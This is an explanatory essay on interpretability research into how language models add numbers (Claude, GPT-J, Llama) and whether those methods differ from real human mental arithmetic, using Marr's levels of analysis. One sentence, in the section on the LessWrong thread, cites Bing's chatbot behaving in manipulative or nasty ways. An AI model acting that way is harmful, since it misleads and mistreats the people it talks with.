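# Do language models compute unlike people? Textbook procedures and real human cognition as the standard of comparison

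## What is being compared, and with what

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text by training on large amounts of it. Nobody programs such a model to add, yet it can. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out how by tracing the activity inside the network between the question and the answer. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published two such studies of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of the test problems was 36 + 59, which the model correctly answers as 95. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that the model computes the rough size of the sum and its exact last digit in parallel, then combines the two, instead of carrying a one.

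Press accounts treated the method as foreign to people. TechSpot, a technology news site, contrasted it with the standard method of adding the ones and carrying the ten, and wrote that the research had found "sometimes inhuman" ways of reaching an answer. Fast Company's *What is AI thinking?* described the model's process as very different from how the average human calculates. It supported this by quoting Joshua Batson, one of the Anthropic researchers, who had said that the model's strategy differs from "the one that you or I were taught in school". Batson was comparing the model's strategy with what schools teach, and the article offers no evidence about how people actually calculate.

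The slip matters because people use findings like this one when they argue about whether systems that learn from human writing are alien minds that produce familiar output. *What is the best argument that LLMs are shoggoths?*, a thread on the LessWrong forum, takes its title from a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that has become a popular image for an alien mind behind a friendly chatbot. One commenter there offers arithmetic as evidence, calling the way models add "very inhuman". Another doubts that anyone understands the algorithms of models or of people well enough to argue the point.

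### What the person did

Each of these descriptions depends on a comparison with a person, usually one doing column addition, the school procedure that adds digits from right to left and carries a one when a column reaches ten. Here is how it works for 36 + 59.

1. Write 59 under 36, so that the 6 stands above the 9 and the 3 above the 5.
2. Add the ones: 6 + 9 = 15. Write 5 at the foot of the ones column and carry the 1 to the top of the tens column.
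3. Add the tens together with the carried one: 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. Write 9 at the foot of the tens column.
4. Read off 95.

The procedure works because 36 + 59 is (3 + 5) tens plus (6 + 9) ones, or 8 tens and 15 ones, and ten of those ones make a ninth ten. The steps have a fixed order because the tens digit depends on whether there is a carry. The procedure also suits paper. *Addition and Subtraction*, a Sonoma State University textbook page that works through 67 + 79, presents it as adding by hand on paper, with a row above the numbers for the carries. Without that row, the person has to remember the 5 and the carried 1 as well as the 3 and the 5 from the tens column.

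Column addition also does not specify how to get the sum of 6 and 9 in step 2. One person may recall 15 as a stored fact, another may count up from 9, and a third may move 1 from the 6 to the 9 and add 10 and 5. The written work would look the same in every case.

"How people add" can refer to the procedure people learn, the procedure they report, or the processes that produce the answer, and these can differ even for one person doing one sum. Suppose an adult who learned column addition at seven is asked how she added 36 and 59. She replies that she added 60 to 36 and took one off. Her reply may be accurate, or she may have reconstructed it from a quicker and less orderly process, in which she recalled that 6 + 9 = 15 and sensed that the total was a little under a hundred. We could establish what she learned from a school syllabus and what she reports from an interview, but we would need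 experiments to find out what produced the answer.

Interpretability researchers study the processes inside a model. Anyone who compares their results with column addition is comparing a measured process with a school lesson. This comparison relies on what can be called the textbook baseline, the assumption that people compute by the procedure they learned. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), considers whether the model might add by recalling answers from a huge memorised table or by using the longhand method from school, then describes the method it does use. Those two options are sensible hypotheses about a model, but they would be a short list of the ways people might add.

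The conditions also differ, because Claude 3.5 Haiku produced 95 without first writing out any steps. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) liken a direct answer like this to mental calculation, and liken letting a model write out intermediate steps to giving it pen and paper. The analogy is loose, as they say, but it is good enough to identify the right human task for comparison, an adult doing 36 + 59 with nothing to write on. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) suggest the same task in passing in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion to the study by Lindsey and colleagues, when they invite readers to do the sum in their heads and compare their approach with the model's.

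### The inference

Laid out in full, the reasoning from the finding to the label runs as follows.

1. The model gets 95 by method X, a rough total and an exact last digit computed in parallel.
2. People get 95 by method Y, column addition.
3. X differs from Y.
4. So the model's computation is non-human.

Premise 3 is hard to dispute if the other two hold. Premise 1 rests on experiments. Premise 2 is also an empirical claim, about how adults do mental arithmetic, but writers who rely on it tend to support it only by appealing to shared memories of primary school. It might be true, but it needs evidence from people, which neither the results on Claude nor the existence of the school procedure can provide.

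Even if premise 2 were true, it would not be enough to establish the conclusion. If some adults carry ones in their heads, other adults could still use method X, or the same adults could use it with other numbers. Calling X "non-human" also requires showing that people do not use it, which is much harder than showing that some people use Y. Similarly, if adults turn out not to carry in their heads, it doesn't follow that they add the way Claude does, since they might use a third method.

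Lindsey and colleagues are more careful than the coverage. They note that the model has memorised the table of one-digit sums, as many people have, and describe the rest of its strategy as "a bit different than standard algorithms for addition used by humans". This description is correct if it refers to pen-and-paper methods, but it repeats premise 2 if it refers to what happens when a person adds.

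### Which level the dispute is about

The neuroscientist David Marr developed a vocabulary for questions of this kind and explained it using addition. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision* (1982), he considers what it takes to understand a supermarket cash register and separates three levels of description.

A description at the computational level covers what a device does and why. A cash register, for example, adds, mapping a pair of numbers such as 36 and 59 to the single number 95. It adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers and shops expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which goods reach the till, or on whether the shopper splits them into two piles and pays for each separately. Returning an item should cancel its price. Marr points out that these conditions, none of which involves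 digits or carrying, together define addition.

The algorithmic level covers how the device represents the numbers and what steps it takes to add them. Marr's example is Arabic numerals with column addition. The representation and the steps depend on each other. The same problem has no columns to add when it is written as XXXVI + LIX. It has columns in binary, as 100100 + 111011, but the ones column no longer produces a carry, and the only carry comes from the leftmost column. Several algorithms will usually work for the same representation.

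The implementation level is the physical material that carries out an algorithm. Marr writes that a child adding from right to left may be using the same algorithm as a cash register, although the register runs it on wires and transistors.

When Claude and an adult both answer 95, they agree at the computational level, at least on this sum. They obviously differ at the level of implementation, since one runs on computer chips and the other on a brain. The dispute is about the algorithmic level. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), one of two recent papers that apply Marr's levels to AI, proposes that every study state which level its main claim concerns, which the word "inhuman" alone does not do.

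Marr's own research shows why a working algorithm is only a candidate for the one people use. In 1976 he and Tomaso Poggio published an algorithm for stereo matching, the task of pairing up points in the images from the two eyes. Experiments on human perception then persuaded them that the brain does not use it, and in 1979 they published another that fitted the human evidence better. Their theory of what the visual system has to compute stayed the same. Such experiments can distinguish between algorithms because, as Marr observes, different algorithms fail in different ways when pushed to their limits. Column addition is also only a candidate, as the 1976 algorithm was before it was checked against people. The other recent paper, *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), likewise assigns the algorithmic level to the methods of cognitive psychology.

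Marr also classes the difference between serial and parallel processing as a difference of algorithm. Claude's parallel paths therefore distinguish its method from column addition at the algorithmic level, which is the right level for this comparison. They distinguish it from human addition only if people add serially.

The algorithmic level has no natural degree of detail. Column addition and Claude's method look alike if they are described coarsely enough ("get the last digit, get the rest, put them together"), and even two adults doing the same sum in their heads will differ if the description is detailed enough. A fair comparison has to describe the model and the person in equal detail, but it is easy to describe the model in more detail because its parts are open to inspection.

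### How researchers find a method inside a model

A language model takes in text as tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a short number. In the addition study, 36 and 59 are each one token, so the network has to recover the 6 and the 9, which are written as separate digits in column addition. The tokens go through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the activity it receives from the layers before it. Within a layer, one component (attention) moves information between token positions and another processes the information at each position. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, yields the next token.

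Working out a model's method from this activity is difficult because a single artificial neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity that stand for some property of the input or output, such as "this number ends in 6". A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a computation. To find the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, easier to interpret, to imitate part of the original. The largest version had 30 million features. They used the second network to graph which features influence which others as the model produces an answer.

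Such a graph is only a hypothesis about the original model. The imitation might reach the same output by different means, and a feature can be active during a computation without contributing to it, much as a speedometer needle moves with a car without propelling it. Researchers can test the hypothesis by changing the feature's activity inside the original model and checking whether the output changes as predicted. For example, given a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude completes it with "Austin". Anthropic reports that when its researchers replaced the activity for Texas with the activity for California, the answer became "Sacramento". If the model had only stored a link from Dallas to Austin, changing the Texas activity should have made no difference.

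Ameisen and colleagues did the same with 36 + 59. When they reversed the activity of the features for the final 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, but the last digit became 8, as if the model had added 9 to 9. This is good evidence that those features help produce the last digit and that the tens digit has another source. However, reversing the features for the 9 produced 91, whereas the same logic (6 + 6 = 12) predicts 92. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

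Premise 1 has limits. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, but don't claim to show how widely those mechanisms operate. Still, their work provides causal evidence about a process. Experimenters can't reverse the representation of the 6 in an adult's brain halfway through a sum, so the evidence about people is less direct. It comes mostly from how long they take, which mistakes they make and which parts of the brain are active.

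## How language models add two numbers

Since 2024 several research groups have traced how language models add two numbers, using interventions like the ones on Claude. They used different models and tools, and they describe their findings in terms of parallel paths, circles, heuristics or digit circuits. Most of the problems resemble 36 + 59. Each number is a single token, and the model has to give the total in one forward pass, without writing out any steps. Apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the models are open and have 6 to 70 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts). All of the models are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

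### A rough total and an exact last digit

Each of Claude's two parallel paths is a short chain of features, active mostly at the equals sign, the last token before the answer. Anthropic's researchers call a feature an "add" feature if it responds to one of the two numbers, a "lookup" feature if it responds to a combination of the two, and a "sum" feature if it responds to a property of the total. The chains for 36 + 59 are as follows.

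- Rough total: "a number near 57" feeds "a number near 36 plus a number near 60", which feeds "a total near 92".
- Last digit: "a number ending in 9" feeds "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which feeds "a total ending in 5".

A further path of middling precision runs between them, and late in the network they converge on 95.

A rough estimate of the total and its exact last digit are enough to determine the total if the estimate is off by less than 5. Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so such an estimate is more than 5 away from every other number ending in that digit. For example, if the estimate is 92 and the last digit is 5, the total is 95, which is 3 away, while the next closest candidate, 85, is 7 away. An estimate that is off by exactly 5 produces a tie, since 90 is midway between 85 and 95, and a larger error gives the wrong total.

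The estimate can be rough, but it has to draw on more than the tens digits. Thirty-something plus fifty-something can be anything from 80 to 98, a range that contains both 85 and 95, so the rough path has to distinguish 36 from 31, at least approximately. Claude needs no separate carry step to turn 8 tens into 9, because the estimate is of the whole total and already includes what the ones contribute.

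To check what each feature responds to, the researchers ran the model on 10,000 problems, one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. They plotted each feature's activity on a grid, with the first number along one side and the second along the other. A feature that depends on only one of the numbers produces stripes. A feature for totals near 92 produces a diagonal band, since 36 + 56, 46 + 46 and 56 + 36 all lie on the same diagonal. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 produces a lattice of points ten apart. These plots completely describe how a feature behaves in two-digit addition, whereas interpretability researchers usually have to guess a feature's label from a sample of texts.

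The researchers use a short piece of algebra to explain why the model has lookup features instead of going straight from the numbers to the total. A feature becomes active when its combined input is above zero. Suppose a feature for "the total is 5" receives f(x) from the first number and g(y) from the second. It should be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, so f(1) + g(4) and f(2) + g(3) must both be positive. Their sum is then positive too, and it equals the sum of f(1) + g(3) and f(2) + g(4). At least one of those two must therefore be positive, so the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4, where the total is not 5. Because no feature of this type can pick out a total in one step, the model uses lookup features as an intermediate step.

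The model also uses these features in text that isn't written as a sum. The researchers found the 6-and-9 lookup feature active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation starts at minute 6 and earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next entry should be minute 45. It was also active in a financial table whose cost column rises by 8,970 from 26,880, to a figure that starts with 35. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, several of the features from 36 + 59 are active just before the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year, 1995.

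To test whether the feature matters there, the researchers replaced it with the lookup feature for 9 and 9. Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, matching the last digit of 9 + 9 = 18. In the original sum, suppressing the rough features for either number disrupted the estimate but not the last-digit path. Reversing the 6-and-9 lookup feature spread the model's answer over a range of about five numbers, roughly what one would expect if the model still had the estimate but had lost the exact last digit.

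The evidence that the paths are separate is therefore good, but it doesn't show whether the last-digit path also affects the tens digit through carrying. Both 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 produce a carry, so neither the change from 1995 to 1998 nor the earlier change from 95 to 98 tests this. Claude's own account can't settle the question either, because Claude describes column addition when asked.

The features can also contribute to a longer calculation. When given a line of code that tests the value of (4 + 5) * 3, Claude correctly completes it with 27. The features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9, but they also activate features that use the 9 as an intermediate result when other features detect that a multiplication follows.

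### Numbers as positions on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how a model represents numbers, rather than starting from features and asking what each one does, as Anthropic's researchers did. They gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the whole numbers from 0 to 360 and recorded its activity after the first layer. Much of that activity rises and falls in regular cycles as the numbers go up, with strong cycles of length 2, 5 and 10. A cycle of length 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and a cycle of length 10 tracks the last digit. Another part of the activity grows with the number, at least up to 99.

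A cycle is easiest to picture as a circle. On a dial with ten hours, the numbers 6, 36 and 96 all point the same way, and the direction gives the remainder after division by 10. A representation of this sort, which gives a number's position on one or more circles, is a periodic code. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and a straight line into one formula for h(a), the model's internal state for the number a:

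h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

Each cosine and sine pair gives the horizontal and vertical position of a point on one of the circles. C is a grid of coefficients, the same for every number, that spreads these nine values over the thousands of values in the model's state. A line and one circle together trace a helix, like a coiled spring, so the researchers call the whole shape a generalised helix. The period of 100 was partly an assumption. The data contain a strong slow cycle, but the researchers chose exactly 100 because people write numbers in base 10.

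A model can add numbers in this form by adding angles, a method known as the Clock. Here is how it adds 36 and 59.

| Period | Degrees per unit | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum of angles | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 180° | 1 (odd) |
| 5 | 72° | 72° | 288° | 360°, the same as 0° | 0 |
| 10 | 36° | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | 5 |
| 100 | 3.6° | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

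When the model adds 36 and 59, no step carries a one. On the circle of period 10, the angles for 6 and 9 add up to more than a full turn, which leaves the angle for 5 and drops the ten. The circle of period 100 represents each number in full rather than digit by digit, so the sum there already includes the ten.

The three smaller circles can correct errors on the largest one, shown in the last row. Neighbouring numbers on the largest circle are only 3.6° apart, so a small error turns 95 into 94 or 96. On the circle of period 2, those two numbers are on the opposite side from 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that this error correction is why models use circles rather than a number line. In a preliminary test, they fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers up to 99. The fit was excellent (R² = 0.997), but adding along the line solved fewer than 20% of problems with totals under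 100, while GPT-J itself solved more than 80%.

To test whether GPT-J uses the cycles in its activity to add, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a problem with the wrong first number, replaced its internal state for that number with the state their formula predicts for the right one, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. (A model scores every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities.) At the most effective layer, the formula raised the score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's real state for the right number and 6.13 for a standard statistical summary with the same number of values. The effect vanished when they shuffled the numbers before fitting the formula, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain its success.

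They could then describe the sum as a sequence of stages in GPT-J's 28 layers.

1. The model represents each number as a helix at that number's own token.
2. A small set of attention components, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies both helices to the last token.
3. The other type of component, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, builds a helix for the total in layers 14 to 18.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

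It is unclear how stage 3 works. Adding two angles here means computing the cosine and sine of their sum from the cosines and sines of each angle. The textbook identity for the cosine is cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the MLPs do something like this, but they couldn't isolate the computation.

The work that inspired the 2025 study had the same gap. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues described the Clock method in tiny, one-layer networks that they had trained only on modular addition, where totals wrap around like the hours on a clock. Circles suit that task more obviously than they suit ordinary addition, which never wraps and which the networks in the 2025 study had learned from general text. Other researchers soon found that some tiny networks use the same circles with a different procedure, nicknamed the Pizza, so finding circles in a model narrows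 down the possible algorithms but doesn't identify which one it uses.

The other two models in the study, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, also represent numbers as helices, but in Llama the helix for the total has a weaker effect on the answer. Llama answers 98% of the 10,000 two-number problems correctly, compared with about 80% for GPT-J and 77% for Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that Llama's MLPs, which have a different design, may support additional methods.

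### An addition module that also handles months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B answers calendar questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, all in one forward pass. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle with twelve positions and could in principle find the answer by moving half-way round from August.

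The researchers located the addition by transplanting parts of the model's state from one question to another. Just before the MLP in layer 18, transplanting the part that carries the starting month changes the answer as predicted almost every time. Just after that MLP, the same transplant succeeds about 80 percentage points less often, and transplanting the part that carries the result starts to work. That MLP evidently combines the two inputs into the result. The same held for questions about weekdays, times on a 24-hour clock and plain sums.

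Next, the researchers inserted the result of 6 + 8 into an unrelated question about months, and Llama tended to answer "February". This worked about as often as Llama answers such questions correctly without interference. In the other direction, inserting the result of "six months after August" into a sum tended to produce 14, or sometimes 114, and never the name of a month. Month questions with sums of 9 and 21 both have the answer September, but their results produced different numbers when inserted into a sum, so the state at layer 18 still represents the full sum rather than a month from 1 to 12. Even when the results came from questions Llama gets wrong, such as "twenty months after October", 63% of the transplants produced the correct sum (30 in this example), so in those cases Llama had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

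Within that MLP, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, do most of the computation. Disabling them cut Llama's accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the others in the MLP cut it only to 86%. The neurons fall into groups that each handle one circle, and the circles have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of the team works, describes the module as solving several small sums at once. For 6 + 8, it finds a remainder of 0 on the circle of period 2, 4 on the circle of period 5 and 4 on the circle of period 10. None of the circles has a period of 7, 12 or 24, even when the question is about weekdays, months or hours.

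Two of the neurons track whether the total is odd or even. Disabling only those two shifted probability from the right answer to the numbers on either side of it, which supports the idea that the small circles correct errors on the large ones.

The most ambitious test tried to control the answer by changing the circles. The researchers used plain sums to learn which directions in the model's state correspond to each circle. They then adjusted the state along those directions during questions about months, so that it would encode a different sum. For example, if Llama is asked which month is four months after March (3 + 4 = 7, so July) and the circles are set to 6, it should answer "June". The intervention worked across months, weekdays, hours and sums, even though the directions were learned from sums alone.

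However, the intervention worked only when the researchers made the circles ten times their natural size. This shows that the circles can determine the answer, but not that they alone determine it at their natural size. Feucht and colleagues acknowledge that later layers may also be using something else, and a footnote in Goodfire's summary calls the story "compelling, but incomplete". The researchers also did not study how Llama gets from 14 to February. Llama can't be using a general skill at finding remainders, because it does badly when asked explicitly for remainders after division by 7, 12 or 24.

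### A bag of heuristics

Before the work on helices, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and Llama 3 8B and 70B have no single procedure for arithmetic. They studied individual MLP neurons at the last token of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems.

Their central notion is the heuristic neuron, which is active when a problem fits a simple numerical pattern and then slightly raises the scores of answers that fit the pattern. One neuron in layer 24 of Llama 3 8B is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. On 226 − 68 it therefore raises the score of the correct answer, 158, but also those of 157 and 171. Other patterns concern the remainder when the result is divided by some number, or the range of one of the inputs. Neurons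 that respond to the result tend to raise the scores of answers directly, while those that respond to only one input mostly pass information to later layers.

The model gets the right answer because many neurons each weakly promote it. Suppose that for 36 + 59 one neuron raises the scores of numbers in the nineties, another raises those of multiples of 5, and a third raises those of odd numbers. All three raise the score of only one number, 95. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag" of heuristics because the order of the contributions doesn't matter and no neuron coordinates them.

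To test how much the bag of heuristics explains, the researchers first identified the components of Llama 3 8B that matter for arithmetic and replaced the activity of every other component with its average. The score of the correct answer stayed at 96% of its normal level, on a scale where replacing every component counts as zero. They then found that about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers, or 1.5% of the neurons there, were enough to preserve most of this performance. When they compared these important neurons with a list of heuristics, 91% of the neurons matched at least one.

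The 91% is a share of neurons, not of the model's behaviour. A neuron counts as a match if the overlap between the problems that activate it most and those the heuristic predicts meets a threshold of 0.6, so a matched neuron can also respond to many problems that the heuristic doesn't cover. The first two figures measure behaviour more directly, but they show only which parts of the model are enough to produce the answer, so they would look the same if those neurons were carrying out the Clock.

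Nikankin and colleagues also found that in Llama 3 8B, about 45% of the neurons important for each operation are important for that operation alone. Addition and subtraction in this model therefore share some of their important neurons, but not all.

### Digit circuits and the last token

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modular Arithmetic* that models use something more organised than a bag of heuristics, with separate circuits working in parallel on the units, tens and hundreds of an answer. They studied three open models, OLMo 2 7B and two versions of Llama 3, all of which take a three-digit number as a single token. Because the digits are not separate in the input, the models must have learned to separate them.

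For each digit position, the researchers selected the neurons whose activity best distinguishes one digit sum from another, such as 7 + 1 from 4 + 2. Then they swapped the activity of those neurons between problems. For example, 347 + 231 = 578 and 261 + 512 = 773. If the units circuit is separate, moving its activity from the second problem to the first should change only the last digit of the first answer, producing 573.

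The intervention often produced the predicted answer, but far from always. On addition problems in Llama 3 8B, it produced exactly that answer 51% of the time for the units digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. The results show more convincingly that the intervention affects the right digits than that its effect is strong, because when the probability of the original answer fell, much more of it went to the predicted answer than to answers with the wrong digits changed. The circuits are also large, and about 60% of the neurons in a typical layer of Llama 3 8B belong to at least one of them.

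The researchers built almost all their problems to avoid carries, but one experiment introduced one. They took the units activity from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12, and inserted it into 347 + 231, which makes 578. If the units circuit passed its carry along, the answer should have become 582. The answer that gained most was 572, with the new last digit and the old tens digit. So in Llama 3 8B the carry information seems to be outside the units circuit. This is a more direct test of carrying than the swaps in Claude, though it doesn't show where the carry information is.

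How a model splits numbers into tokens affects how it adds them. Gemma 2 9B reads and writes numbers one digit at a time. When it is about to write the first digit of a three-digit answer, it has a large circuit for the hundreds, a smaller, short-lived one for the tens, and none for the units. The tens circuit may determine whether there is a carry into the hundreds. A model that writes its answer digit by digit from left to right has to account for a carry before it writes the digit that the carry comes from.

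A model processes every token in parallel, so it could begin to combine two numbers at the second one, well before the equals sign. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested how much Llama 3 8B relies on this ability. For nearly the first half of the model's 32 layers, they replaced the state at each token with an average over many problems that have the same token in the same place but different numbers elsewhere. The state for 36 could then still reflect that it was 36 and part of an addition problem, but could hold no information about 59. They then let the last token receive information from the other tokens only in layers 15 and 16.

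This stripped-down model solved 99.5% of the three-number sums that the full model solves. It could not add the first two numbers at an earlier token and then add the third, so Llama does not need to do so. For sums of two numbers in symbols the figure was 85%, and in Llama 3.1 8B it was 77%. GPT-J and Pythia needed seven or eight layers of transfer rather than two, and their stripped-down versions still solved only about 65% and 62% of the sums that the full models solve.

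The layer numbers from separate studies of the closely related Llama 3 and 3.1 are consistent. Information about the two numbers reaches the last token in layers 15 and 16, the addition module follows in layer 18, and Mamidanna and colleagues could clearly decode the answer at around layer 24. Work on another model suggests that the approximate size of a total may emerge before its exact value. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, decoded the intermediate states of GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 44 layers. For larger sums, they found numbers of about the right size at layer 28 and the correct total only from about layer 35. But this technique applies the model's final output step to earlier layers, so it can miss a total that an earlier layer holds in another form.

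### One mechanism or several

Two of these papers have titles that seem to contradict each other, since in one models use trigonometry and in the other they do arithmetic without algorithms. Both papers cover GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Much of the conflict is only apparent, because a heuristic neuron that is active when the total is a multiple of 5 is active at one position on the circle of period 5. The 28 neurons in Llama's addition module would mostly count as heuristics if examined individually, and as parts of a periodic code if examined together. Anthropic's researchers see a similar correspondence in Claude, where the last-digit path resembles the circle of period 10 and the rough path resembles a less precise version of the larger circles.

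Digit circuits also fit this account, at least in part. When Baeumel and colleagues inspected the most selective neurons in each circuit, they found one that responded to even totals in the units circuit and one that responded to totals from 900 to 999 in the hundreds circuit. They suggest that heuristics may be fragments of digit circuits. Their check was small and qualitative, but it makes sense that a neuron for a range of a hundred numbers would help with the hundreds digit. The last-token result concerns where and when the computation happens, so it is compatible with any of these accounts of what the computation is.

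One remaining disagreement is whether a model ever represents the total itself before it produces an answer. In the strictest version of the bag-of-heuristics account, neurons raise the scores of answers, and the total exists only as the answer with the highest score. The transplants in Llama 3.1 8B count against this version. If layer 18 only raised the scores of number tokens, then inserting its result from 6 + 8 into a question about months should have made Llama more likely to output "14". Llama output "February", so later layers were evidently using the 14 as a quantity. In Claude, however, Anthropic's researchers found almost no features for the complete total until the last few layers. The difference could come from the models or from the methods used to study them.

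Accounts of the tens digit also differ. In Claude it comes from an estimate of the whole total, whereas in Llama 3 and OLMo 2 it supposedly has its own circuit. The two accounts are hard to tell apart on problems without carries. Problems with carries should distinguish them, because a circuit that used only the tens digits would get those wrong. The carry in Llama 3 8B isn't in the units circuit, so it could come from an estimate of the total like Claude's, but no experiment has tested this yet.

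The circle account is probably incomplete. Claude has features for totals that begin with particular digits, such as those in the nineties, and Anthropic's researchers note that circles do not describe these features well. In GPT-J, the helix formula did worse than a standard statistical summary on division, multiplication and a simple equation, which suggests that the model's representation of numbers has structure that the helix misses.

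Each group measured something different, so it is hard to put a single figure on what remains unexplained. In GPT-J, 1% of the neurons are enough for 80% of the problems the model can solve, and when Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to those neurons with values from their formula, the model kept about three-quarters of that performance. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 28 neurons leave a gap of nine percentage points, mostly on problems where both numbers are large, and the researchers think they missed some neurons for the longer periods. It is also unclear how the model still gets 24% of sums right without the 28. There is no comparable figure for Claude. The second network that Anthropic trained to imitate it reproduces its internal activity with an error of about 22%, and the method takes as given where the model's attention goes, without explaining it.

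All of these studies also start from the easy case of two short numbers and a clear instruction to add them, so they leave out the machinery a model needs to recognise that a problem calls for addition. The stripped-down version of Llama 3 8B works perfectly when the prompt asks for the sum in words, as in "The sum of A and B is". But it keeps only 0.5% of the full model's correct answers on word problems about how many cookies John and Jane have together, and 0.1% when the sum is in a line of Python code. The full model solves more than 99% of both kinds of problem.

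## Three views of whether these methods are non-human

None of these studies found a model doing column addition from right to left. People who accept that result still disagree about whether the methods models use are non-human. Some think these methods are foreign to human thought. Others think the contrast depends on a mistaken view of how people think. A third group accepts that the methods may differ from ours but denies that this shows whether a model can really add.

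### The case that the methods are foreign

The LessWrong thread about shoggoths dates from March 2024, a year before Anthropic published its research on how Claude adds. The person who started it wanted evidence that a model's internal reasoning differs greatly from a human's even though its output sounds human, and that the model would therefore behave very differently in conditions far from its training. Someone cited the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The questioner replied that manipulative or nasty behaviour is quite human, and asked for hints of a different cognitive architecture.

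Another commenter suggested looking at mistakes in arithmetic, reasoning that a model that thought a question through as a person does would add more reliably than the models of the time did. The models' mistakes also seemed unlike those of a person at any stage of development, since someone who can add three-digit numbers can probably add five-digit ones. Someone else blamed much of the trouble on tokens, which hide a number's digits from the model and also make it bad at spelling. The response was that tokens contribute, but that the way a model adds is "very inhuman" even if its output on common, easy sums looks human.

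That remark was an inference about an unseen method, based on mistakes. Such inferences can be sound because, as Marr pointed out, different algorithms fail in different ways. But the expectation about five-digit sums fits a person using pen and paper, who repeats the same step for each extra column. Someone adding 48,276 and 35,957 mentally has to keep track of far more than someone adding two three-digit numbers. The comparison with human development therefore relies on the unstated assumption that people use column addition.

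Later writers could draw on interpretability results. TechSpot called some of Claude's ways of reaching an answer "truly odd". The Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions (IAIFI) published an unsigned summary of Kantamneni and Tegmark's paper. The summary's writer found the results "genuinely strange" and concluded that language models "don't add numbers the way we do, or the way a calculator does". Goodfire's researchers suspect that Llama counts months differently from their readers.

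A better argument for the same conclusion starts from how models represent numbers and needs no assumption about carrying. GPT-J places each number up to 99 on a line and several circles at once, and few people would report thinking of 36 that way. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found a sharp and unexpected break at 100 along the direction in which GPT-J's states for the numbers from 0 to 360 vary most. They took it to mean that the model represents three-digit numbers differently from shorter ones.

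The argument can also draw on mistakes that people would not make. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2021) describes a famous example, though he disputes what critics conclude from it. An image-recognition network labelled a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After researchers added a pattern of noise that people can't detect, it labelled the image as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The researchers compared such networks to a Potemkin village, convincing on ordinary images but fake behind the façade. Llama's wrong answers about months are similarly odd. In many of them, it has added correctly and only failed to turn the sum into a month, which most people who had got that far could probably do.

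Models also learn differently from people. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, trained on more than 160,000 recorded games and then played over 100 million against versions of itself. Buckner estimates that Lee cannot have played more than 50,000 in his life. In arithmetic, the important difference may be the kind of training rather than the amount. Anthropic's researchers suggest that Claude learns to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, but has to learn to do sums "in its head" without such hints. A teacher shows a child a procedure and corrects the steps, whereas training to predict the next token rewards Claude for the right answer, whichever internal steps produce it.

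One commenter in the LessWrong thread used differences like these in a thought experiment about sorting every living person and every language model by how similar their thinking is. Models lack bodily senses, are trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and learn by a different rule. The commenter expected these differences to outweigh the ones that language and culture make between people, so humans and models would form separate clusters. Another commenter argued that if Earth had several intelligent species with different minds, a model could be identical to a member of at most one of them, so it might learn to write like a species without thinking like it.

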